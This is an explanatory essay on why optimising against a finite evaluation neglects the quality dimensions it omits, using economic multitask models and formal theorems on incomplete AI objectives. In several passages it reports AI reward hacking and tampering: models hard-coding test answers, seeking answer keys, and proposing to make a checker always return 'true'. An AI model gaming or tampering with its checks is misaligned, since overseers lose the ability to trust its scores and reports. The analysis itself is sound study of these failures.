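# Why optimising against a finite evaluation favours what it measures over what it omits

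## What does it mean for an evaluation to leave out something that matters?

An evaluation gives a score to a piece of work or to the system that produced it. Schools evaluate pupils with exams, employers evaluate staff with sales figures, and AI developers evaluate language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to write and answer questions) with ratings, automatic checks and standard tests. Most work can be better or worse in several respects, called quality dimensions. An answer to a medical question, for example, may be accurate or wrong, clear or muddled, and frank or evasive about what nobody knows. An omitted dimension is one that matters but can change without changing the score.

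The argument about omitted dimensions has four premises: several qualities matter, the score depends on only some of them, resources are limited, and whoever or whatever does the work allocates effort according to the score. The conclusion is that the omitted qualities will get too little effort, since any effort spent on them could have gone into raising the score. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) turn these premises into axioms about AI systems, chosen so that no researcher in the field should be able to deny any of them. The premises are hard to deny, but exactly what follows from them is less obvious, and a small example helps.

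### Ten hours, two qualities

A writer has ten hours to spend on a report for a client who cares about accuracy and clarity. Each quality is worth the square root of the hours spent on it, so the report is worth √a + √c, where a and c are the hours spent on accuracy and clarity, and a + c = 10. Each extra hour on a quality adds less than the one before, so the first hour on accuracy adds 1 but the fourth adds only about 0.27. The best plan is therefore to split the hours evenly, which makes the report worth √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47.

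Now suppose the client pays according to a score that measures only accuracy. Time spent on clarity earns nothing, so the writer spends all ten hours on accuracy. The score rises from 2.24 to 3.16, a gain of 41%. But clarity now adds nothing to the report's value, so that value is also 3.16, which is 29% less than with an even split. The writer didn't cheat, and the client measured accuracy correctly.

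Economists call the client the principal, whose goals count, and the writer the agent, who acts for the principal. The ten hours are the effort budget. The accuracy score is a proxy, a stand-in for what the client wants. Its coverage is one half because it responds to only one of the two dimensions.

The size of the loss depends on two assumptions in the example, both of which the clear-cut premises leave open. The first is that returns diminish. If each hour added the same amount whatever came before it, every split would be worth the same and ignoring clarity would cause no loss. The second is that work on accuracy does nothing for clarity. If each hour of checking facts also did as much for clarity as fifteen minutes of direct work on it, the 10–0 split would be worth 4.74, against 4.83 for the best split, and the loss would shrink from 29% to about 2%.

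Evaluations tend to leave out what is hard to measure. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe a system that ranks videos or posts for users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers score revenue and engagement quality but leave out diversity and well-being. How hard something is to measure is a poor guide to how much it matters, so an evaluator who measures only the simplest things can easily leave out something important.

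### How a score shapes a language model

A language model has a limited answer length, limited computation for producing the answer, and limited training. Scores affect these resources in two ways.

One is training against a reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a second program, the reward model, which predicts human preference and gives any new answer a single number. They then adjust the language model over many rounds so that answers with high numbers become more likely. To keep the model from drifting too far from a reference version, training maximises the average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is a measure of the distance between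 the two models multiplied by β, which sets its strength.

Developers can replace the human raters with another AI model or, for mathematics and programming, with automatic checkers. These include answer keys and unit tests, which are short programs that check whether a piece of code gives the right output. Such checkers are objective but narrow. As Wang and colleagues point out, they reward the final answer and ignore the steps that led to it, so where a guess can produce a correct answer, the evaluation leaves out whether the reasoning was sound.

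Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, whatever produced it. The model can therefore appear to divide its effort with the score in mind, even if it doesn't want a high score.

The other route is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. Developers run a model on the tasks and publish the result, often as the percentage solved, beside the results of rival models. Publishing a result doesn't change the model, but benchmarks influence later models because people use the rankings to decide what to improve and what to release. Rewards and benchmarks are both proxies. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests for working code.

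### Faults that are easy to confuse with omission

A proxy that leaves nothing out can still fail through misweighting, which means counting a dimension for more or less than it is worth. If the client's score counted clarity at half its value, the writer would score highest by spending eight hours on accuracy and two on clarity. The report would then be worth 4.24, a loss of 5%, compared with 29% for omission. With diminishing returns, even a small weight gives the writer reason to spend some time on a dimension, because the first hour achieves so much.

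In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested both rewards that omit a concern and rewards that give it the wrong weight. They trained agents in four simulated environments on nine deliberately faulty rewards, then scored each agent on the true reward. In a pandemic simulation, the agent tightened or loosened social-distancing rules, and the true reward balanced health, the economy and political cost. One faulty reward ignored political cost. Larger models trained on it imposed restrictions early, before the public could see much sign of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low, but the political cost made the true reward fall. Another faulty reward included all three concerns but gave health too little weight, and the true reward did not fall.

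The contrast fits the arithmetic above, but it is no rule. In a traffic simulation, a reward that merely under-penalised lane changes did lower the true reward. Over the whole set, five of the nine faulty rewards did harm and four did not. (Pan and colleagues file the missing political cost under "ontological" errors, where the proxy uses different criteria to capture the same concept. In the terms used here it is an omission.)

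Mismeasurement is a fault in the judge, which gives credit for a dimension the score is supposed to track even when that dimension is absent. Wang and colleagues give the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that receive the same score. Rogero recalls an older example, in which a simulated claw was supposed to grab a ball but hovered in front of it, and the human observer thought it had caught the ball. In the extreme case, where a judge can never tell a valid proof from a plausible one, mismeasurement becomes omission, because validity no longer affects the score. Short of that, a mismeasured dimension needs a better judge, while an omitted one needs to be added to the score.

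A system can also tamper with the process that computes its reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes this reward tampering from reward gaming, which exploits a mistake in the reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes the same distinction and excludes gaming from its scope. In one excerpt that Rogero reprints from the reasoning of OpenAI models in training, the model proposes to get around the checking function by making it always return "true". Wang and Huang add, as a conjecture, a case between gaming and tampering, in which a system leaves the evaluator's code alone but produces work so complex that the evaluator can no longer assess it well.

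Nearly all of these cases are commonly called reward hacking, which means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve, or that harm, what the proxy stands for. Most of the incidents that Rogero collects from 2025 and 2026 involve cheating, such as models hard-coding answers to tests or searching for the answer key. They show that models under training follow scores closely, which is one premise of the omission argument. But they are weak evidence for its conclusion, which concerns honest work that favours what the evaluation measures over what it omits.

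Having too few test questions makes an evaluation less precise about what it covers, which is a different problem from leaving something out. A model that would solve 80% of all possible accuracy questions will typically score about four percentage points above or below that on a test of 100 of them, by chance. Choosing the top scorer from many models therefore partly selects for luck. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this the regressional effect and write it as M = G + noise, where M is the metric and G the goal, so selecting for a high M also selects for high noise. More questions shrink the error, to about 0.4 points with 10,000 of them, but if they all test accuracy, the evaluation still doesn't measure clarity.

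### Goodhart's law

Many writers would call the ten-hour example a case of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned blog post that reads as Goodhart's own account, says that central banks in the early 1970s wanted to control inflation through the money supply. Each targeted the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. The post describes the law as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

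Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the regularities in Goodhart's law can be real and still depend on the institutions in place when economists collected the data. The best-known version of the law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is broader and comes from Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, an anthropologist's commentary on the audit of British universities. Manheim and Garrabrant say that wide use has stretched the law, perhaps until its meaning is ambiguous, and they list four different mechanisms that people call by its name.

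Omission is one way a statistical regularity can collapse when a score becomes a target, as the ten-hour example shows. Imagine that before the client introduced the score, writers put in different numbers of hours but always split them evenly between accuracy and what the score omits. A report's total worth would then be exactly twice its accuracy score, so the client would expect a report with an accuracy score of 3.16 to be worth 6.32. Once accuracy becomes the target, a report with that score is worth only 3.16, because writers now spend all their hours on accuracy. The regularity collapses even though the score measures accuracy as well as it did before.

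The omission argument depends on a limited budget. Manheim and Garrabrant consider a goal with several causes, only some of which are related to the metric. In their simplest model, the missing cause acts like extra noise, which makes the metric a poorer guide without pushing the missing quality in any direction. But when the measured and missing qualities compete for the same hours, optimising the metric reduces the missing one. The omission argument therefore predicts that the missing quality will fall, while the popular form of Goodhart's law doesn't predict a direction. The omission argument covers fewer cases, though, because it doesn't explain lucky test scores or a judge who falls for a bluff.

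### Less than is best, less than before, worse overall

Because the example started from an even split, it didn't distinguish between three things "neglect" could mean. Clarity might get less effort than would be best, it might decline from its earlier level, or the whole report might end up worse than before. Each claim is stronger than the one before it, and from other starting points the weaker claims can be true when the stronger ones are false. In every row below, the writer ends with ten hours on accuracy and none on clarity.

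| Hours at the start (accuracy–clarity) | Worth at the start | Worth at the end | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 2.00 | 3.16 | stays at zero |
| 2–1 | 2.41 | 3.16 | falls from 1.00 to zero |
| 5–5 | 4.47 | 3.16 | falls from 2.24 to zero |

In all three rows, clarity gets less than the five hours that would be best. It declines only where the writer had been spending some time on it, and the report as a whole gets worse only in the last row. If the score leads a writer to put in ten hours instead of three, the report is less clear but worth more to the client. Moving to 10–0 makes the report worth less whenever the writer was already using all ten hours and spending some of them on clarity.

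Formal papers on AI prove different claims under different assumptions. Wang and Huang's central theorem shows that the system's effort falls short of the best possible allocation, regardless of where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if optimisation of an incomplete proxy converges, it drives the omitted attributes to their minimum, but they note that this "may not even be suboptimal". They use a separate theorem, which requires further conditions, to prove that the principal ends up worse off.

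The shared term "reward hacking" obscures the difference. Wang and colleagues define it as behaviour that maximises the proxy while actively degrading or bypassing the intended objective, whereas Wang and Huang use it for a less than optimal allocation of effort. A reader told that reward hacking is inevitable under any finite evaluation could easily conclude that training must leave people worse off. But the theorem behind that claim is compatible with the second row of the table, where the client gains.

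## Why do people paid by a measure neglect unmeasured work?

The writer in the ten-hour example had a fixed number of hours, so every hour spent on accuracy was not spent on clarity. Most employees can also choose how hard to work, and many would do a fair amount of the unmeasured work without any bonus. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic account of how to pay such people. It tries to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and their staff respond to bonuses. Earlier theory, which assumed that each worker had a single task, couldn't explain this.

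Their main example was a dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected the bonus to make teachers work harder, while critics expected teachers to drill the basic skills on the test instead of encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

### The multitask model

A teacher chooses how much effort to put into basic skills (t₁), which the test measures, and into higher-order thinking (t₂), which no test measures. The school's benefit depends on both. B₁ is the added benefit from one more unit of effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the added benefit from one more unit on higher-order thinking.

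Effort t₁ on task 1 and t₂ on task 2 costs the teacher C(t₁, t₂), expressed in money. The marginal cost of a task is the cost of one more unit of effort on it. C₁₁ is the rate at which the marginal cost of task 1 rises with effort on task 1, and C₂₂ is the same for task 2. C₁₂ is the rate at which the marginal cost of one task rises with effort on the other. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes, as when an evening spent on test drills leaves the teacher too tired to plan a debate. If it is negative, they are complements, as when a lesson that teaches fractions well also makes it easier to teach reasoning.

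The test score equals t₁ plus random noise with variance σ₁². The school pays a fixed salary plus a bonus of α for each point of the score. Because the score is noisy, the bonus makes the teacher's income uncertain. If the teacher has risk aversion r, this uncertainty costs them exactly ½·r·α²·σ₁² under the model's assumptions (normally distributed noise and a particular utility function). The best bonus maximises the joint surplus, which is the school's benefit minus the teacher's cost of effort and this cost of risk. The salary doesn't affect the joint surplus because it only moves money between the school and the teacher.

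Holmstrom and Milgrom had shown in earlier work that a bonus proportional to the score is the best contract of any shape if the agent adjusts effort continuously over the period and can see the results accumulate.

The teacher works on basic skills until the marginal cost equals the bonus α, and on thinking skills until the marginal cost is zero, because that work earns nothing. The teacher will therefore work on thinking skills only if some work is pleasant, and Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that it is, up to a limit. Whether people work a little without a bonus makes no difference in a model with one task, but it matters a good deal here, because a bonus can draw effort away from thinking skills only if the teacher was already putting some in.

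Suppose the school raises the bonus slightly. The teacher does more of task 1. This changes the marginal cost of task 2, so the teacher adjusts task 2 until its marginal cost is zero again. Each extra unit of t₁ therefore changes t₂ by −C₁₂/C₂₂. After both adjustments, t₁ rises by 1/(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂) for each unit added to the bonus.

For the two sides together, an extra unit of t₁ brings a benefit of B₁, less the teacher's marginal cost, which equals α. The change in t₂ that comes with it is worth −B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂. Against this stands the extra risk, which costs r·σ₁²·α for each unit of bonus. At the best bonus the gain and the cost balance, which gives Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula:

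α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·σ₁²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The numerator is the value of the measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The denominator is larger, and so the bonus is smaller, when the measure is noisy or the teacher dislikes risk.

### Substitutes and complements

Suppose the two kinds of effort are equally valuable and equally costly, with B₁, B₂, C₁₁ and C₂₂ all equal to 1, and that r·σ₁² is also 1. The table shows how the best bonus changes with C₁₂. The last three columns give changes relative to a fixed salary alone.

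| Tasks | C₁₂ | Best bonus | Measured effort | Unmeasured effort | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 0.5 | 0.29 | +0.38 | −0.19 | +0.10 |
| Independent | 0 | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Complements | −0.5 | 0.86 | +1.14 | +0.57 | +0.86 |

In all three cases the unmeasured task gets less effort than it should. If the school could dictate effort on both tasks, it would raise unmeasured effort by 0.67, 1 and 2 units respectively. But unmeasured effort falls below its earlier level only when the tasks are substitutes. When they are complements, the bonus for basic skills also improves the teaching of thinking skills. The joint surplus rises in every case because the school took the unmeasured task into account when it set the bonus.

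When the two kinds of effort are substitutes, a school that ignores thinking skills would set B₂ to zero in the formula and get a bonus of 0.57, twice the best one. Unmeasured effort would then fall by 0.38, and the joint surplus would be the same as under a fixed salary. If the school paid the full value of each point, a bonus of 1, the joint surplus would be 0.5 lower than under a fixed salary. So in this model, whether an incomplete measure makes the whole outcome worse depends on how heavily the principal rewards it.

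Removing all noise from the score would not solve the problem either. When the tasks are substitutes, the best bonus would still be only 0.5, half the value of the measured work.

### When the best bonus is zero

If the tasks are still substitutes but thinking skills are worth twice as much as basic skills (B₂ = 2), the numerator is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, so the best bonus is zero. If thinking skills are worth even more, the formula gives a negative bonus, which is a fine for good test results. A teacher who can lower the scores without personal sacrifice would do so to avoid the fine, so the school does best with no bonus, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

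The optimal bonus is also zero when the tasks are perfect substitutes, as they were for the ten-hour writer. The burden of the work then depends only on total effort, not on how it is divided between tasks. The teacher puts each hour wherever it pays best, so any bonus for one task alone attracts all the hours.

Holmstrom and Milgrom explain why homeowners who hire a contractor to remodel rarely offer a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and very disruptive. The contractor can put effort into finishing on time, which is measurable, or into courtesy, care over detail and helpful advice, which are not. Suppose the job is worth nothing to the owner without some of the unmeasured work. For a fixed price, the contractor will willingly do a certain amount of work and doesn't mind how it is divided, so the owner can ask for a sensible mixture. With a bonus for punctuality, the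 contractor puts all their effort into finishing on time. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk.

The explanation fits commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality and bonuses for punctuality are common. But the result depends on two strong assumptions, that the job is worthless without attention to unmeasured work and that the contractor is indifferent about how to divide effort between measured and unmeasured work. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a rival explanation in a footnote, that homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would void an agreed deadline.

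### Distortion as an angle

The economist George Baker focused on the quality of the measure. In his 1992 model, which *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) builds on, the agent, but not the principal, knows when an action will raise the measure and when it will raise real value. Strong incentives encourage the agent to use this knowledge, but they reward acting where the measure responds most, which may not be where the work does most good. Risk aversion plays no part in this model, or in any of the six incentive models that the review *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) emphasises, which cover "get what you pay for" problems among other topics.

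*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by just two properties, distortion and risk. Distortion can be pictured as the angle between two arrows. The coordinates of the first are the value to the principal of a unit of effort on each task, and the coordinates of the second are the amounts by which the same effort raises the measure. If the arrows point the same way, pay based on the measure rewards the tasks in the right proportions. The wider the angle, the greater the distortion, and Baker proposed the cosine of the angle as an index of how closely the arrows align.

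Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, relates the index to the surplus a bonus can achieve. If the tasks are independent and equally demanding and nobody minds risk, the best bonus on a measure achieves a share of the greatest possible surplus equal to the square of the cosine. When two tasks are equally valuable and the measure responds to only one, the angle is 45 degrees and the share is 0.5. If the measure also responds to the second task, at half the rate of the first, the share rises to 0.9. As in the ten-hour example, giving a dimension too little weight loses far less of the surplus than leaving it out.

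But the angle describes only the measure, and Budde's main point is that the surplus depends on how people respond to it. He gives an example with complementary tasks in which the original index is 0.5 although the measure can deliver three quarters of the possible surplus. His corrected index compares the direction of the agent's effort with the best direction. For the teacher, ignoring noise, it gives 25% of the possible gain when the tasks are substitutes (C₁₂ = 0.5), 50% when they are independent and 75% when they are complements (C₁₂ = −0.5). The test leaves out the same thing in all three cases, so an evaluator who knows only which dimensions a score omits can't yet tell how much of the possible gain will be lost.

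### What employers and workers do

Researchers can check whether employers weaken bonuses where important work is hard to measure, and whether workers neglect that work when bonuses stay strong. The evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite is mostly about what employers do.

Some of the evidence comes from makers of electronic components, many of which used their own salespeople in some districts and independent representatives in others. Independent representatives typically work for strong commissions. If selling also involves building goodwill, which is very hard to measure, the theory implies that a firm should be wary of strong commissions and prefer its own staff. Anderson and Schmittlein found that the best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard managers thought it was to measure an individual's sales. Firms also favoured employees where work other than selling, such as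 promoting new products, mattered more. The amount of company-specific training, which is emphasised in a rival theory of the firm, had no significant effect.

When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, fast-food companies such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus on sales or profit. The restaurants were otherwise much alike. On Holmstrom and Milgrom's reading, franchisees can safely have strong incentives to sell because they also own the long-term value of the business and lose money if they let it run down. A salaried manager doesn't own that value, so a large sales bonus would give the manager a reason to neglect it.

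Both patterns fit the model, but they were known before it, and they concern the contracts that firms choose, so they don't show how much a badly chosen bonus harms the unmeasured work. On that question, Prendergast's (1999) survey of research on incentives in firms reports that recent studies had illustrated workers moving towards the activities that earn them money. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026), which applies the multitask model to AI benchmarks, lists teaching to the test, performance pay in health care and policing statistics among the known cases.

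Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate the distortions that testing can cause with the case of a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her geography pupils the answers to a statewide test of basic skills. Like the cheating by AI models, this case is weak evidence that other work suffered. To establish neglect, a researcher has to measure the unrewarded work separately, before and after the reward begins, and preferably compare it with the same work in places without the reward.

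When tasks are substitutes, the standard model recommends weak incentives on all of them, but some common pay arrangements don't follow this advice. Universities reward publications much more sharply than teaching, and companies publicly committed to environmental and social goals still pay their chief executives almost entirely in shares. Many social enterprises combine a social mission with bonuses for commercial tasks. One possible explanation is that the stated goals are for show, and Chaigneau and Sahuguet report that another researcher has called the weak environmental bonuses "window dressing".

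Their own explanation is that employers choose whom to hire as well as what to pay. In their model, a manager divides a fixed resource between a well-measured goal and a poorly measured one, and dislikes departing from his or her preferred split. A strong bonus pushes the manager towards the well-measured goal. If the manager cares more about the other goal than the employer does, that preference counteracts the bonus, and the employer can keep the bonus strong without losing the unmeasured work. A university might therefore pay academics for papers and hire people who love teaching, so that teaching isn't neglected.

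This result is so far only theoretical, and the same pay packages could also be window dressing. Unlike window dressing, Chaigneau and Sahuguet's model implies that executives with weak environmental bonuses should tend to be those who care most about the environment. The model also suggests a limit to how far the teacher example generalises, because two employees under the same bonus may neglect quite different amounts of unmeasured work.

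### An AI objective as an incomplete contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) applied these ideas to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. They start from the complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation. Such a contract would align the agent with the principal perfectly, but people can almost never write one. They can't foresee every situation, drafting takes effort, and a court can't enforce terms about things it can't verify. Real contracts are therefore incomplete, and economists study how to get the best results from them.

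Designers of AI systems meet similar obstacles when they write a reward function, the rule that tells a system in training how good each action is. They don't think of everything, engineering is costly, and nobody knows how to teach a system some of the things they want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a faulty reward is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system circled around the targets collecting points without finishing the race.

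They draw one of their main lessons for designers from the multitask model. A designer can easily reward a self-driving car for reaching its destination quickly without speeding or crashing, but rewarding it for making room for other drivers so that traffic flows is much harder. If these goals compete, the designer may do better to reward speed less than they could, or in some cases not at all, just as the school may do better with a small bonus or none.

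However, employees and trained systems handle gaps in a measure differently. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays for each box carried across a room and doesn't mention a vase that later appears in the way. The worker walks around the vase because breaking it could lead to a bill, a bad reputation or embarrassment, and because the worker knows that any court or neighbour would treat "don't break things" as part of the agreement. A robot whose reward counts only boxes has no such implied terms, so it takes no account of the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution must give AI systems a way to consult outside norms, as people do.

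They also raise an objection to their own analogy. An employee has private interests and needs a reason to serve the employer, whereas the designer of an AI system chooses its goal. They answer that a conflict still arises when the stated reward differs from what people want, because the system then scores well on the reward even where that makes people worse off.

This answer restores the conflict of interest, but the economic argument still does not fully apply. A trained model receives no wage, so it has no uncertain income to dislike, and the risk term in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula has no obvious counterpart. It also has no evident cost of effort, which matters more. In the teacher's case, the question was how large the bonus should be. Without a cost of effort, the size makes no difference, because doubling every reward leaves the same behaviour with the highest reward.

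In the usual training of language models, the closest thing to a cost of effort is the penalty for drifting from a reference version of the model. Halving the reward has the same effect on the best attainable behaviour as doubling that penalty, so a designer can in effect offer a weaker bonus by raising the penalty. The reference model's behaviour then corresponds to what the teacher would do for a fixed salary, and C₁₂ describes whether moving the model towards the measured quality makes the omitted one harder or easier to improve. A limit on answer length tends to make it harder, because a sentence serving one quality can displace a sentence serving the other, while skills that serve both qualities tend to make it easier. The balance may differ between pairs of qualities, and it can't be determined from the reward function alone.

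## When does optimising an incomplete objective leave us worse off than before?

In the multitask model, a small bonus could protect unmeasured work because effort was a burden to the teacher, but it is not evidently a burden to a trained system. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled a system that keeps raising its score until no further gain is possible, to find out when this leaves the principal worse off than at the start.

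### A world with limited resources

The model describes the state of the world, s, by L numbers, s₁ to s_L, one for each attribute (quality dimension) the principal cares about. The principal's utility U(s) rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same.

A constraint function C represents limited resources. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, and C rises with every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses up some of a fixed allowance. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest level it can reach.

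The principal relies on an AI system to change the world but can't write down everything that matters, so gives the system a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes. The proxy rises with each of those J attributes.

The system begins at the starting state and changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states. In the long run, the proxy must approach the highest value any feasible state allows, or grow without bound if there is no highest value. The model does not specify the route, so the two theorems hold whatever optimisation method the system uses.

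### Where optimisation ends

By Theorem 1, if the system settles in some final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. To prove this, suppose the system settled while an omitted attribute was above its floor. Lowering that attribute slightly would free some of the allowance, because C rises with every attribute. The system could then raise the proxy by using the freed allowance to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. The supposed final state therefore did not have the highest possible proxy value, so the system could not have settled there.

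This result is harsher than the one for the teacher, whose unmeasured work fell only when the two tasks were substitutes. The difference comes from the assumption that C rises with every attribute, so cutting an omitted quality always frees resources for the measured ones. That isn't true of complements, where cutting the unmeasured work makes the measured work harder. Whether the theorem applies to a real score therefore depends partly on whether the omitted quality competes with the measured ones.

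### Gains that turn into losses

Theorem 1 covers the omitted attributes but not the principal's total utility. To see how the total can behave, imagine a company that lets an AI system run its customer support desk. The company cares about speed (s₁) and thoroughness (s₂). Zero is the ordinary level of each, and negative numbers are worse than ordinary. Let utility be

U = −exp(−s₁) − exp(−s₂)

This is always negative, and closer to zero is better. Each further improvement in a quality helps less, and each further decline does more harm. The constraint is s₁ + s₂ ≤ 0, so at the limit, gaining a unit of speed means losing a unit of thoroughness. The desk starts out slow and thorough, at (−1, 1), and the proxy measures only speed. We assume the system always uses the full allowance, so s₁ + s₂ = 0.

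| Speed, thoroughness | Utility | Value of speed, per unit | Value of thoroughness, per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 1 | −3.09 | 2.72 | 0.37 |
| 0, 0 | −2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1, −1 | −3.09 | 0.37 | 2.72 |
| 3, −3 | −20.1 | 0.05 | 20.1 |

At first the company gains, because it gives up thoroughness worth 0.37 per unit for speed worth 2.72. At (0, 0), the best feasible state, a unit of each is worth the same. But the proxy still rewards more speed, and every exchange past this point is a loss. At (1, −1) the company's utility is back to its starting level, and by (3, −3) it is far lower.

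The last two columns show what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call sensitivities. An attribute's sensitivity is the extra utility from a little more of it divided by the extra allowance it uses, (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ). In the example, a unit of either attribute uses one unit of allowance, so the sensitivity is exp(−sᵢ).

They prove that the gains turn into losses of any size if the omitted attribute can fall far enough and three conditions hold. First, the sensitivity of each attribute never rises as the attribute grows, and shrinks towards zero. Second, U and C are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute. Third, increasing any attribute always uses up the allowance at no less than some minimum rate. The support desk meets all three conditions.

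### The general condition

Theorem 2 replaces these conditions with a more general one called compactness. For any utility level u, the set of all states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and are worth at least u, ignoring the floors, must be compact. For sets of this kind, that means the set is closed (it includes its own edge) and bounded (it doesn't stretch to infinity). So a world pushed far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or worse than u.

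For the support desk, we can set u to the starting level, −3.09. In any state at least that good, neither quality can be below about −1.13, because that quality's term alone would pull utility under −3.09. The two qualities also can't add up to more than zero, so neither can exceed about 1.13. All the states at least as good as the start therefore fit into a small box.

The proof of harm starts with the compact set of states worth at least u. One of these states has the highest proxy value in the set. From that state, the system can raise the proxy value further by lowering an omitted attribute and raising a mentioned one, as in Theorem 1. The highest proxy values therefore lie outside the set, among states worth less than u, and a system that keeps approaching the maximum proxy value must eventually reach those states. The argument holds for every u, however low, and for every incomplete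 proxy, provided that an omitted attribute can still be lowered.

Compactness is also necessary in the limited sense that, where it fails, there is at least one incomplete proxy and one route along which utility keeps returning to some fixed level, however low the floors are. *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth's philosophical reply to the model, gives an example in which two features x and y can add up to at most 5 and utility is x + 2y. If the proxy is y, each added unit of y removes one unit of x, and the principal gains on every exchange without end. If the proxy is x, the exchange runs in reverse and the principal loses without end. The choice of attributes in the proxy can therefore affect whether the principal gains or loses when compactness fails, but it cannot prevent eventual loss when compactness holds and the floors are low enough.

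### The floor under an omitted quality

Omitting something from the objective doesn't by itself leave us worse off than before. Suppose a script that every support agent must follow keeps thoroughness from dropping below −0.5. The system then stops at (0.5, −0.5). Thoroughness has fallen from 1 to −0.5 and is lower than it should be, but the company is better off than at the start, because utility has risen from −3.09 to −2.26.

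In this example, the company breaks even if the floor is −1 and ends up worse off than it began if the floor is lower. That threshold applies to a desk that started at (−1, 1). If the desk had started at (0, 0), which is already the best state, any floor below zero would mean a loss.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the system's states as "unboundedly undesirable in the limit", which is a stronger claim than their theorem supports. Because utility rises with every attribute, it can't fall below its value when every attribute is at its minimum. The theorem shows that the loss can reach any size if the minimum is low enough, so for a real evaluation the size of the harm depends on how bad the omitted quality can get.

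Their content recommender example shows the same limit. Utility is the sum of four attributes: revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being. The squares of these attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. The best feasible state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, full optimisation raises both to 7.07 and leaves diversity and well-being at zero, for a total of 14.1.

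As with the ten-hour writer, the starting point determines whether this is a loss. A recommender ends up worse off if its total starts above 14.1 and better off if it starts below. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine a system that starts with high diversity and well-being, and in their plots every pair of proxy attributes eventually produces a loss.

They explain this by saying that the example meets the conditions of Theorem 2, but the example doesn't quite fit the model. The model requires the constraint to rise with every attribute. Here the attributes are squared, so pushing well-being below zero would use up allowance instead of freeing it. However low the floor, a system optimising revenue and engagement quality gains nothing by pushing well-being below zero, and the total stays at 14.1. The example shows how optimising an incomplete proxy can undo its own gains, but it can't show unlimited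 loss.

### Does the loss have to be unlimited?

Neth objects that compactness is too weak, because it can hold without any harm following, as the floors show, and also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. Proxies can surely do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

One of Neth's examples illustrates both points. The principal cares about happiness (x) and beauty (y), neither of which can fall below zero, and utility is x + y. The constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, whose left side rises with both. The best state has 3.32 of each, for a utility of 6.64. If the proxy is happiness alone, the system ends with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. A principal who started with 2 of each gains a little utility, while one who started with 3 of each loses almost a third. If the utility scale is compressed so that every value lies between 0 and 1,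 without changing the ranking of states, the system ends in the same state and the same principals gain or lose, but compactness no longer holds.

In its place, Neth proposes two conditions. Minimal Balance holds if at least one omitted feature is above its floor in every best feasible state. When it holds, fully optimising the proxy can't reach a best state, because doing so drives every omitted feature to its floor. Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is above its floor now, and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present one. In that case, full optimisation leaves the principal worse off than before. In the happiness example, Minimal Balance holds from either starting point, but Actual Balance holds only for the principal who starts with 3 of each.

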